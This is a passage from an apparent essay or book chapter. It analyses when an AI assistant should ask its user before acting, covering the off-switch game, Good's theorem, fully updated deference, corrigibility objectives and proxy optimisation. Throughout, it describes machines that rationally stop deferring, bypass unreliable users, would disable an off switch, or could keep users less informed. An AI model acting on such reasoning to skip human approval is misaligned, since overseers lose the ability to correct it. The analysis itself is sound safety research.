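Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good, who showed that, under certain assumptions, free information never makes a decision worse on average. Schwarz gives a compact version of the proof in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Someone who chooses now must pick one option for every case, so the best they can get is the maximum of the averages. If they learn first, they can pick the best option in each case and get the average of the maxima, which can't be smaller. In the dinner example, the maximum of the averages is 1 and the average of the maxima is 7.

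The comparison with Good's theorem isn't exact, because the theorem's decision-maker is free to choose after learning something, while a machine that proposes and waits has to accept the answer. This matters a great deal when the person answering can be wrong, though not when they are always right, since the machine would then have no reason to go against a "no". Suppose the assistant is 95 per cent sure that cancelling would help, and its user answers correctly 80 per cent of the time. Asking and obeying has an expected value of 7.4, compared with 8.5 for cancelling without asking. The assistant could also ask, hear "no" and cancel anyway, because it would still put the probability of benefit at about 0.83. That is consistent with Good's theorem, since the information does no harm, but it doesn't help either, because the assistant would cancel whatever the user said.

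### How reliable the person has to be

Let *p* be the probability that an action would help, *g* the gain if it does and *l* the loss if it doesn't. Suppose the person answers correctly with probability *r*, whichever case it is. Acting is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*. Asking is worth *rpg* − (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*l*, because the person approves a share *r* of the good actions and lets through a share 1 − *r* of the bad ones. If acting beats doing nothing, asking is at least as good as acting when

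$$r \ge \frac{pg}{pg + (1-p)l}$$

For the dinner this comes to 7/13, or about 0.54. A user who tossed a coin would make asking worth only 0.5, which is less than acting, but anyone noticeably better than a coin would be worth consulting. The threshold rises with the machine's confidence:

| Probability that cancelling helps | Value of cancelling without asking | Value of asking a perfect judge | Reliability needed |
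|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.98 |

The more confident the machine is, the more reliable the person must be to justify asking, because a confident machine expects most refusals to be mistakes. This reliability threshold is also the point at which a refusal would change the machine's decision. Below it, the machine would still expect cancelling to do more good than harm after a refusal.

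Whether to ask depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. Critch and Krueger's rule that a machine should defer whenever the person is more likely to be right holds only when *g* and *l* are equal, in which case the threshold is *p*. In the dinner example, a user who is right 60 per cent of the time is a worse judge than the assistant, which is right 70 per cent of the time if it always cancels. Asking this user still has a higher expected value than acting, 1.8 compared with 1, because a wrongful cancellation is twice as bad as a missed one. If the possible loss rises from 20 to 100 while the assistant is 95 per cent sure, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.66. This gives the assistant good reason to ask before doing anything that could go badly wrong, even if that outcome is unlikely.

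Rob's hotel booking is the opposite case. Rob is 90 per cent sure, the average gain is 45 and the average loss is only 5, so the threshold is 0.988. Neth calculates that Rob should book without asking if Alice's answer has more than about a 1.2 per cent chance of being wrong, an error rate that mishearing alone could produce.

If acting looks worse than doing nothing, asking should be compared with doing nothing, so (1 − *p*)*l* replaces *pg* in the numerator. At *p* = 0.5, the assistant would not cancel the dinner without asking, and it should ask only a user who is right at least two-thirds of the time. A less reliable user would approve too many harmful cancellations.

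### People who err more when less is at stake

A single reliability figure is convenient but unrealistic, because people are more likely to notice a disastrous proposal than a slightly bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the noisily rational model for this. The person allows the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\tau}}$$

which is the exponential choice formula from earlier, applied to two options worth *U* and 0. (The paper writes *β* for the noise parameter *τ*.) With *τ* = 10, the calendar user would approve a helpful cancellation about 73 per cent of the time and a harmful one about 12 per cent of the time. Asking is then worth 4.4, well above the 1 from acting. If the assistant is 95 per cent sure, asking the same user is worth 6.8 and acting is worth 8.5.

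For a machine whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the gain from waiting becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π′(*U*) is the slope of π, or how much more willing the person becomes to allow an action as it gets better, and *P*(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules what the machine would have done alone. If the person overruled it at random, the machine's expected loss would be |*μ*|*P*(*C*). But the person tends to stop bad actions and allow good ones, which adds an expected benefit of *σ*²*E*[π′(*U*)]. Waiting is better when this benefit exceeds the expected loss. As the machine becomes certain, *σ* and the benefit shrink to zero, so it has no reason to consult anyone who makes mistakes.

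For some people, this seems the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They argue that giving this passenger "a big red off switch" would be reckless, because it is clear what the car should do, and a toddler who noticed a problem with its driving could not understand it or respond sensibly. They add that the argument depends on the passenger's capacity to reason, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell extended the example to an ordinary adult in a self-driving car, who would need time to turn their attention back to the road and might do worse than the car's best guess in the meantime.

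The toddler is an easy case, though, because almost everyone thinks adults should decide for toddlers. Mill also excluded children from his principle, but he did so because they are not yet mature, not because someone else was sufficiently sure of being right. The formula doesn't distinguish adults from children. At *p* = 0.99, an adult who is right about their own evenings 97 times in 100 falls below the threshold, so the assistant has the same kind of reason to bypass them as the car has to bypass the toddler.

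Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, called this "calculated deference" and said it made him nervous, because the calculation could go wrong if the machine misunderstood what he wanted. He would prefer a machine that did as he asked even when it thought he was mistaken. Hadfield-Menell replied that calculated deference is the best policy within the model, so it can't do worse there than always obeying. Any case for always obeying must rest on what the model leaves out, which he and Smitha Milli studied in a later model of obedience.

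### Any beliefs and any pattern of errors

The bell curve and the exponential formula make the algebra manageable, but neither is essential. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) let the machine have any beliefs about *U* and the person make any pattern of errors. They show that the choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is beneficial, its average value if it is, its average value if it isn't, and the two probabilities that the person decides correctly, one for each case.

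The proof treats a person who sometimes errs as a rational player whose goal is random. With some probability the player wants what is best for the person, and otherwise wants the exact opposite. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rightly object that this is a counterintuitive picture of human error. The arithmetic still holds, because there are only two possible answers, so a person who makes a mistake gives the same answer as one who wanted the worse outcome.

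In the notation used above, with *r*₊ for the person's reliability when the action would help and *r*₋ for their reliability when it would hurt, acting beats asking if

$$p\,(1 - r_{+})\,g > (1-p)\,r_{-}\,l$$

The left side is the benefit lost when the person rejects good proposals, and the right side is the harm avoided when they reject bad ones. When the two reliabilities are equal, the comparison reduces to the break-even formula. (The corresponding corollary in the paper omits a term, and as printed it would mean that acting is never better than asking.)

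The two kinds of error need to be separated because a user who is right more often can be less useful to ask. One user might approve 95 per cent of the helpful cancellations and catch 40 per cent of the harmful ones, perhaps because they say yes to most things when tired. Another might be so protective of their evenings that they approve only half of the helpful cancellations but catch 95 per cent of the harmful ones. At *p* = 0.7 the agreeable user is right 79 per cent of the time and the protective user 64 per cent, yet asking the agreeable user is worth 3.05 and asking the protective user 3.20. Asking a user who approves everything is worth exactly as much as acting without asking, however often their "yes" is correct.

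### The price of an interruption

So far, the calculation has ignored the time and patience that a question takes. If these are worth *c* to the user, the required reliability rises to (*pg* + *c*)/(*pg* + (1 − *p*)*l*). For the dinner, a *c* of 2 raises it from 0.54 to 0.69. Even a perfect judge is worth asking only if (1 − *p*)*l*, the expected harm from acting without asking, is more than *c*. When the assistant is 95 per cent sure, this harm is only 1, so a question isn't worth asking if *c* is more than 1.

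*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a similar threshold for a warehouse robot. The robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way, so fetching an item from the top shelf at speed would probably bring down the stack. For a floor operator who puts safety ahead of speed, the attempt would be worth −840 on average, and asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot does not know whether this operator has that priority. If she would understand the question as a warning, the robot should ask whenever the probability that she puts safety first is above 100/840, or about 0.12.

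The rule is simplest when all mistakes are equally bad. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised agents, proves that a machine should then ask the user when its chance of being wrong without asking exceeds the chance that the user's answer is wrong plus the burden of the question, counting a mistake as 1. If the machine would be wrong 30 per cent of the time and the user 10 per cent, it should ask if the question is less than a fifth as bad as a mistake. The rule holds only if the user is equally likely to err in either direction. *CAPTURE* also notes that the proof is not evidence of how accurately real people answer.

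Software designers have long had to decide when a program should ask. Microsoft's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* mentions LookOut, a research system advertised on television in 1998, which recognised a user's intentions and decided when to open a dialogue. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same kind of reasoning to agents built on language models. Their agent writes several possible questions and estimates how likely each answer is. For each question, it calculates how much the answer would improve its final choice on average, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest score, or acts if no score is positive. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. These tasks had correct answers that the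 researchers could score, and the researchers set the penalty themselves.

For a real user, somebody has to estimate the nuisance of a message. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a utility function inferred from choices has no natural unit, so this nuisance can only be measured relative to the value of something else, such as what the person already has. The calendar assistant would have to put the nuisance of a notification on the same scale as a free evening or a missed dinner. If it overestimates the nuisance, it will cancel too much without asking.

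### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the person knows something relevant about the action's value and that their answer reflects it. What they know may be a fact rather than a preference. The calendar user, for example, may know that Thursday's dinner is a farewell for a friend who is moving abroad, which the diary doesn't mention. But a person can also lack the crucial fact. Tong's warehouse operator can't see the bracket, and given what she knows, the retrieval is worth +49 on average, so she might approve it unless she takes the robot's question as a warning. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when each side knows things the other doesn't, giving the person more information can even make the machine wait less. The argument also assumes that there is a right answer. Joe may have no true preference between cake and fruit, as Infante and colleagues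 suggest, and if he doesn't, it makes no sense to ask how reliably he reports it.

The off-switch result also assumes that the machine already aims at the person's welfare. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises this objection and notes that how to give a machine that aim is a difficult open problem. An assistant that maximised time spent in an app would have no use for the user's opinion of the dinner and would treat a "no" as an obstacle. The theorem shows that a machine with the right goal need not resist correction, but it can't make a machine with the wrong goal safe.

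The machine also needs to have the right amount of uncertainty about what the person wants. If it can't learn anything more about this, only the average value of an action affects its choice, so designers can discard the rest of the distribution. Discarding it is a mistake when the machine can ask. For example, an assistant that stored only the average value of +1 for cancelling the dinner would cancel it without considering the 30 per cent chance of doing serious harm. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy choices. A version that kept only a single best estimate never left the decision to the person, while three versions that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

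Programming in extra doubt can make a machine too unsure to act on good estimates. Suppose a user answers correctly 80 per cent of the time. If cancelling really helps with probability 0.7 but the assistant believes 0.95, it acts alone and averages 1, when asking would have given 4.4. If the true probability is 0.95 and the assistant believes 0.7, it asks and averages 7.4, when acting would have given 8.5. Overconfidence therefore loses 3.4 in this example, and excess doubt loses 1.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that encouraging it to wait reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

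Good's theorem has its own assumptions, which Neth questions. The machine must choose whatever has the highest expected value and be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly when it gets an answer. Asking must also change nothing except what the machine knows. Schwarz gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who is better off not learning the villain's identity first. Similarly, an assistant that asks its user whether they would enjoy a surprise party spoils the surprise.

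Even if all of this holds, the argument covers only one of the reasons to hesitate before acting on a welfare estimate, that the estimate might be wrong. If Betty's estimate were perfect, she would gain nothing by consulting Allan, and even a slight drawback to consulting him would make her skip it.

The game is also played only once, and the person's answer is the machine's only source of information about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives may change if the machine has other sources. It might then do better to disable its off switch, learn what it can elsewhere and decide for itself. The calendar assistant already has another source, because it can read its user's messages.

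## Formal results on when a machine stops deferring

The argument for asking assumes that the person knows at least as much as the machine, that the machine values the answer, that the machine's starting beliefs are sound and that the question has a right answer. When one of these assumptions fails, a machine that aims only at the person's welfare may act without asking, in some cases even if the person never makes a mistake.

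### When each side knows something different

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* keeps the rules of the original game but lets the person and the machine each see only part of the situation. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files, and an assistant obtains code to do it. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

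| User's system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks, and its question doesn't reveal the type of code. A user with version 1.0 expects −1 on average and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 expects +2 and approves. Over the four combinations, this averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code, which averages (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best result available. An assistant that never asked would average only 0.5, so asking is still useful here.

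The user in this example is perfectly rational. She refuses legacy code on version 1.0 because she can't tell it from the modern code that would crash her computer.

The machine can always wait for approval without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to ask if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, the paper shows that a machine can sometimes do better by asking less when the person knows more. In a second variant of the example, the system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B. Running type A is worth +1, −2 and +3 on the three systems, and running type B is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking, which averages 1. If she sees the whole number, it does best by running type A without asking and asking only about type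 B, which averages 4/3. The extra digit lets her judge type B properly, but only if she can assume that a question is about type B.

Giving the machine less information can also make it ask less often. The paper describes an assistant that fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks when there are few or some. If it can only tell whether there are few or more than a few, it asks only when there are few.

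If the assistant can tell the user which code it has, she can make every decision correctly, and the average in the first example rises to 2. But letting it say only a little can make it ask less often. In the next example, the assistant sees one of three signals (X, Y or Z), the user sees one of four, and every combination is equally likely. The table gives the value of acting.

| User's signal | Assistant sees X | Assistant sees Y | Assistant sees Z |
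|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If the assistant can send no message, it should always ask, and the user should approve only when she sees signal 4, for an average payoff of 2.5. If it can choose between two messages, it should use them to distinguish X from Y and act alone when it sees Z, which averages 3.29. Asking every time would average at most 3.25, because one message would have to cover two signals. With three messages, it can tell the user which signal it saw, so it should again always ask, and the average is 3.46. (The table adapts the paper's example, raising one payoff from 1 to 1.5 because asking every time does equally well with the original figure.) If X and Y are made rarer and their stakes raised to match, going from no message to two can move the assistant from always asking to almost never asking.

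In all these examples, acting without asking is better for the user as measured by the payoffs, so it is odd to call it a failure. The paper replies that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, and that designers should know about the incentive either way. A more troubling result is that giving a user more information can lower the average payoff if she doesn't work out what a question implies about the machine's knowledge. An assistant that controlled what she saw could therefore have a reason to keep her less informed.

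The calendar assistant should therefore include its evidence in the question. The user learns very little from "Shall I cancel Thursday?" alone. If the assistant adds that she has slept under six hours on nine of the last fourteen nights, she can combine this with what only she knows, such as that Thursday's dinner is a farewell.

### A machine with no use for the answer

Neth gives two reasons why a machine might not wait for a person's decision. One is that it might not value learning, because real machines may not meet two conditions of Good's theorem: maximising expected utility and being certain to update correctly.

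Designers might deliberately build a machine that pays extra attention to bad outcomes, as many people do. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, such an agent can rationally refuse free information. The dinner shows how. Suppose the assistant is 95 per cent sure that cancelling would be worth +10, with a 5 per cent chance that it would be worth −20, and its user answers correctly 85 per cent of the time. A cautious assistant starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Cancelling at once then scores

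$$-20 + 0.95^2 \times 30 \approx 7.1$$

If the assistant asks and hears "no", it will put the probability of benefit at 0.77. Its caution will then make it leave the dinner alone, since cancelling would score about −2.2. Looking ahead, it expects a gain of 10 with probability 0.8075, a loss of 20 with probability 0.0075 and otherwise nothing. This scores

$$-20 + 0.9925^2 \times 20 + 0.8075^2 \times 10 \approx 6.2$$

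The assistant therefore prefers not to hear the answer, even though it would be free to ignore it. It expects most refusals to be mistaken, and it knows that a refusal would make it too cautious to go ahead with a cancellation that would probably help. An ordinary expected-utility machine would ignore the refusal. Caution can thus remove the reason to consult anyone, even though it sounds like a safety feature.

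The condition about updating is also hard to meet. Nobody expects to find a fast general method for the class of problems that includes exact Bayesian updating, so real machines will only approximate it. Neth adds that a machine that understood it was a physical system would give some chance to its own updating going wrong. However small that chance is, there is some situation in which refusing free information maximises expected utility. The guarantee therefore fails, though such situations may be rare.

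Neth's other reason is that the person's answer may mislead the machine, as in the hotel booking. People may lie, deceive themselves or answer strategically, and however small the chance of a wrong answer, a machine that is confident enough will stop deferring. By the break-even formula, once the assistant is more than 99.95 per cent sure about a dinner, asking a user who is right 999 times in 1,000 is no longer worthwhile. Designers could program the machine to treat people's answers as infallible, but it would then misunderstand people in every other task too.

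Neth accepts that it is reasonable for a machine to ignore an answer that is probably wrong, provided its prior belief is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down human values correctly. They could make the machine uncertain and rely on it to ask. If whether the machine asks depends on its prior, designers have to get the prior right, which may be just as hard. Neth borrows an example from Stuart Russell in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough that people would accept this, it will not ask them first.

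### Starting from wrong beliefs

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) concerns machines whose model of the person is misspecified. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) Neth cites it for the point that misspecification can also stop a machine from deferring. The calculation for the dinner is short. An assistant that believes cancelling would help with probability 0.95, and that its user is right 85 per cent of the time, values cancelling at once at 8.5 and asking at about 7.9. It acts. If the true probability is only 0.5, the results are very different:

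$$\text{acting: } 0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 20 = -5$$

$$\text{asking: } 0.85 \times 0.5 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 0.5 \times 20 = 2.75$$

The user loses 7.75 because the assistant didn't ask, and the belief that made its proposal bad also led it not to ask. Asking is supposed to protect people from bad estimates, but a machine doesn't ask when it is most confident, even if its confidence is unjustified.

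A mistake about the stakes has a similar effect. Suppose the probability of 0.95 is correct, but the assistant doesn't know that the remaining 5 per cent covers farewells and other events that would each be a loss of 100 to its user instead of 20. Cancelling at once is then actually worth 4.5, and asking is worth about 7.3. The assistant still cancels without asking, because that is better by its own figures.

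Refusals need not correct the error. Imagine that the assistant does ask for a while. It treats 0.95 as settled for each event, but it allows a 10 per cent chance that its user answers at random. A user who is right 85 per cent of the time would refuse 18.5 per cent of such proposals, while a random one would refuse half. After five refusals in a row, the assistant is about 94 per cent sure that the user answers at random. She may simply have been telling it that friendships matter more to her than sleep. Since its model has no place for that possibility, it explains her refusals by her carelessness and stops asking. More refusals would only strengthen this conclusion. (Simulated machines whose models omit something the person cares about can fail in related ways.)

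A machine with a wider range of hypotheses would do better. Five refusals in a row would be very unlikely on its original assumptions, so it might become less confident in its figure of 0.95. This works only if the designers included a hypothesis close to the truth.

### When the machine has learned enough

A machine with sound beliefs may also stop asking because it has nothing left to learn from the person, or because it expects to learn the same things another way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, called this the problem of fully updated deference. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains it with a machine that considers three utility functions equally likely to be correct and believes its programmers know which one is.

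The machine begins to act on the first function and sees the programmers walk towards the off switch. It infers that the first function is wrong, but it doesn't know which of the other two is right. If it keeps running, it can only pursue a compromise between them, whereas if it shuts down, the programmers will pursue the right one, though perhaps less skilfully. It should prefer to shut down whenever it expects their efforts to produce a better result than its compromise would.

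A small example shows how this can change. Suppose the calendar assistant knows that its user mainly wants either rest or company, with equal probability. A week planned for the right goal is worth 10 to her, a week planned for the wrong one is worth 0, and a compromise is worth 5. A week she plans herself is worth 7, because she knows what she wants but is worse at scheduling. Leaving the planning to her is therefore better than the compromise. But the assistant could also keep control and read her messages to find out which goal is right before planning the week. If it expects to identify the right goal more than 70 per cent of the time, this is better than leaving the planning to her.

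Even before it has learned everything, the machine has a reason to avoid being switched off if it can foresee learning enough to do better than its programmers. Arbital discusses giving the machine doubts that no observation could settle, but this doesn't help. The machine has a reason to defer only if people's behaviour is related to the right goal, and in that case it can learn about the goal by watching them. Otherwise, it acts on its average estimate.

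Arbital largely accepts that a machine which has learned what is good for people can be allowed to stop asking. If designers could write a prior that reliably led to the right values once the machine had seen enough evidence, they could tell it to improve itself as fast as possible. The dispute is over whether anyone can write such a prior. Arbital's article reports that, as of 2017, no formal proposal had survived criticism. If the prior leads to the wrong values, a machine that has seen all the evidence will have those values and no uncertainty left that could make it defer to people. On this view, the danger when a machine finishes learning comes from a misspecified prior, and a machine with the right values could stop asking without causing harm through error.

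Another reply is that a machine can go on seeking information while it acts, so learning and acting need not be separate stages. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* reports that Rohin Shah and colleagues favour assistance games partly for this reason, since one policy covers both what the machine learns and what it does. This fits a personal assistant well, because its user makes new friends, changes jobs and may grow tired of the choir. The assistant will probably never be fully updated, and asking may remain the easiest way to find out. The reply is weaker for a machine that can predict these changes from other data. Arbital's argument requires only that the machine know enough to expect better results if the person is not in charge, which can fall short of complete knowledge.

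People might also want to stay in charge, in which case a machine that learned everything about them would learn this too. It would then have a lasting reason to ask, but their wish to stay in charge would be only one part of its estimate of their welfare, and Mill would demand more than that.

### Options a person cannot rank

The standard game assumes that a person comparing two options either prefers one or finds them equally good. But someone torn between a quiet evening and a friend's dinner may be unable to compare them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, drop this assumption. They prove that a person forced to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the machine. The person may choose differently on different days, and the machine will treat this as error.

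Suppose the calendar assistant's user can't rank the two kinds of evening, so she approves half of its proposed cancellations whatever they are. The assistant, which is 70 per cent sure that cancelling helps, concludes that she answers correctly about half the time. That is below the threshold of 0.54, so it starts cancelling without asking. This is perverse, because the assistant stops consulting her as if she weren't paying attention, when in fact she finds the decision hard.

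In their earlier paper on the off-switch problem, Benavoli and colleagues represent such conflicts by giving each option several scores instead of one. Compared with going to the dinner, cancelling might score +3 for rest and −2 for friendship. One option beats another only if it is higher on at least one score and lower on none. This also distinguishes being torn from being indifferent. If the host offers a small bonus for cancelling, such as sending over some of the food, an indifferent user should prefer to cancel. A torn user may stay torn, because a slightly better evening at home doesn't make up for missing their friends.

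When outcomes are judged on several scores, a machine that is unsure about a rational person's values never has an option that is strictly better than asking. This result is weaker than the original because asking may not be strictly better than acting at once, so the rule allows the machine to do either. In another version of the model, the person can answer "both" when two options are too close to tell apart, and the machine must then decide how to value that answer. If it judges asking by the worse of the two outcomes, it will ask less often than if it judges by the better one.

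*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) objects that keeping several objectives only postpones the problem until the machine has to act. The machine must then weigh the objectives against each other, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking every time would be impractical on a large scale. The objection is strong for a system that makes millions of decisions an hour, but less so for an assistant whose user faces a few such conflicts a month.

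Incomparability changes the purpose of asking the user. Like Joe with his cake and fruit, she may have no existing preference to report. She then settles the matter by choosing, and the reason to ask her is that how she spends her evening is her decision.

### Making deference a goal of its own

The machines considered so far ask because asking is expected to improve someone's welfare, so they stop when that expectation changes. A designer could instead give the machine a separate goal of waiting for approval and rank it above everything else. Benavoli and colleagues (2025) take this approach to shutdown. Because a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh any finite value placed on obedience, their machine compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. This drops the Archimedean property, that enough small gains add up to more than any large one.

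Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gets a similar ranking from ordinary weights. ("Corrigible" means open to correction and shutdown.) The machine has five objectives and maximises their weighted sum. Finite weights are enough because Nayebi caps the value of the task at some number *B*. Taking *B* = 20, as for the dinner, and an all-or-nothing penalty for large effects, these weights satisfy the conditions of the theorem:

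| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 83 |
| Keep the off switch working | 0, falling to −1 if it stops working | 43 |
| Tell the truth | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 42 |
| Avoid large or irreversible effects | 0 or −1 | 41 |
| Do the task well | −20 to +20 | 1 |

A machine that acts without waiting loses 2 × 83 = 166 points on the first objective. It can gain at most 165 points on the others: 84 on truthfulness, 41 on avoiding large effects and 40 on the task. The best policy therefore always waits. Similar comparisons show that it also never lies and never has a large effect it could have avoided. Usefulness affects the choice only among policies that meet all three conditions.

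This proof uses neither the machine's confidence nor the person's reliability. An assistant built this way would ask about the dinner whether it was 95 or 99.99 per cent confident. It would also ask in the file-deletion game, whatever code it had. If it couldn't say anything about the code, always asking would average 1, while the best policy averages 1.75. But Nayebi's machine can send truthful messages, and if it can name the type of code, the average rises to 2.

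The guarantee depends on the machine having these objectives, which in practice it would learn from data. Nayebi proves that small errors lead to a small probability of failure, where failure means acting without approval, lying or having an avoidable large effect. With the weights above, that probability is at most 2.33 times the sum of the planning error and four times the error in the learned score. The total score can vary by more than 300 points, yet an error of just 0.1 in the learned score raises the bound to 0.93, which guarantees almost nothing. Wider gaps between the weights would help. The error must also be small in every possible situation, not just on average, which is hard to check for a learned model.

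The results are weaker when the machine acts repeatedly. Nayebi's proof then requires the machine to discount the future so heavily that the next step counts for less than a third as much as the present one, unless the designers also limit the rewards. If each step were a day, the machine would give the day one week from now less than a two-thousandth of the weight it gives today. A further result shows that the person will benefit over many steps if every step is worth at least *B*. Since *B* is also the most that any step can be worth, this result applies to almost no realistic case.

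### What fixed deference costs

A machine that always waits for approval can still do harm. Nayebi proves this with an example in which a person approves everything, the proposed action is worth −2 and stopping is worth −1. The machine asks, tells the truth, gets approval and brings about the worse result. A machine could also disable its off switch and then do something useful, so openness to correction and benefit to the person are logically independent.

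For a single decision, Nayebi guarantees that the outcome for the person is no worse than zero on average if two further conditions hold. Stopping must not itself be harmful on average, and the person must be vigilant, which means always stopping the machine when their evidence suggests that stopping would be better. The vigilance condition brings back much of the dependence on a reliable person that the ranked objectives seemed to avoid. Those objectives give the machine a reason to ask even if the person is unreliable, but asking only does good if the person responds reliably.

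The calendar user who agrees to everything when tired is not vigilant. Suppose cancelling the dinner would help with probability 0.5. Under ordinary welfare maximisation, the assistant would leave the dinner alone, which is worth 0. Under Nayebi's first objective, dropping the proposal scores as badly as acting on it without permission, so the assistant asks the user, who says yes. Cancelling then gives an average result of −5. The assistant may truthfully tell her that it thinks cancelling is a bad idea, but that will not help if she approves everything.

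The loss is smaller when the person wrongly refuses. If the assistant is 95 per cent sure and the user is right 85 per cent of the time, always asking lowers welfare by about 0.6 on average when the assistant's confidence is justified. When the true probability is only 0.5, always asking raises welfare by 7.75 on average. Always asking therefore produces more welfare overall if more than about 7 per cent of the assistant's confident estimates are overconfident in this way.

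An assistant that accounted for this 7 per cent could lower its confidence, and its ordinary reasons for asking would then apply. A fixed rule is most useful when the designers know something about the assistant that its own estimates don't reflect. They might have tested a thousand of its confident estimates and found that a tenth were badly wrong, or they might distrust any prior they wrote themselves. This is a good argument for using a fixed rule in consequential decisions, where one overconfident mistake can do more harm than many unnecessary questions.

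The argument for requiring permission is weak when the action is trivial. The first objective penalises silencing a notification without permission as heavily as cancelling a farewell dinner, and it gives no weight to the user's time. The guarantee of benefit also depends on the user being vigilant, and a user who has to approve forty small actions a day may stop reading the requests.

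## Formal results on incomplete measures and limited action

If users stop reading their assistant's requests, designers have good reason to let it take small actions without asking. It then acts on its own measure of what is good for the user, without anyone checking each decision. Frey and Stutzer applied Goodhart's law mainly to people who manipulate the numbers, but a measure can also fail when nobody manipulates it. It may leave out something the user cares about, or score some actions too high, and choosing the action with the highest score tends to select those errors.

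### What the measure leaves out

Suppose the calendar assistant's user has 12 free evening hours each week. She spends *x* of them resting and *y* with friends, and her welfare is √*x* + √*y*, so each further hour of either adds less than the one before. The assistant has data only from her sleep tracker, so its measure of her welfare is √*x*. She currently rests for three hours a week.

| Hours of rest | Hours with friends | Measure | Welfare |
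|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.73 | 4.73 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.45 | 4.90 |
| 9 | 3 | 3.00 | 4.73 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.46 | 3.46 |

She benefits from the first three hours that the assistant moves from friends to rest. By nine hours of rest she is back where she started, and by twelve she is much worse off, although the measure has risen throughout. A designer who tested the assistant only over the first three hours would see the measure and her welfare rise together and might conclude that the measure was sound.

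*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and a machine whose measure includes only some of them. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, if the machine settles on a state that is best by its measure, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, moving resources from an omitted attribute to a measured one would improve the machine's score.

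Their main theorem identifies when that is disastrous. If changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimising any incomplete measure will eventually push welfare below any given level. Without the first condition, there is no such guarantee. That condition typically holds when each extra unit of a good thing adds less welfare than the last, with the gain shrinking towards zero.

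The proviso about how far things can fall matters in practice. If the user's friends always insisted on three hours of her company, the assistant could never raise her rest above nine hours, and she would end up no worse off than when she began.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers can include two of these in the measure. Whichever pair they choose, total utility rises at first, then falls below where it started. These results come from the model, not a real product, and the theorem doesn't predict how soon the decline will begin. For the calendar user, every change was an improvement until rest reached six hours.

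### Freezing the rest, or revising the measure

One remedy is to make the machine leave every omitted attribute as it is. Any gain on the measure is then a real gain, since nothing else has changed. The calendar user's hours are all in use, so an assistant that had to preserve her nine hours with friends could not add rest. If she spent only seven hours with friends and wasted two, it could turn those two into rest and raise her welfare from 4.38 to 4.88. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this remedy is difficult because the machine has to preserve many things that nobody has listed.

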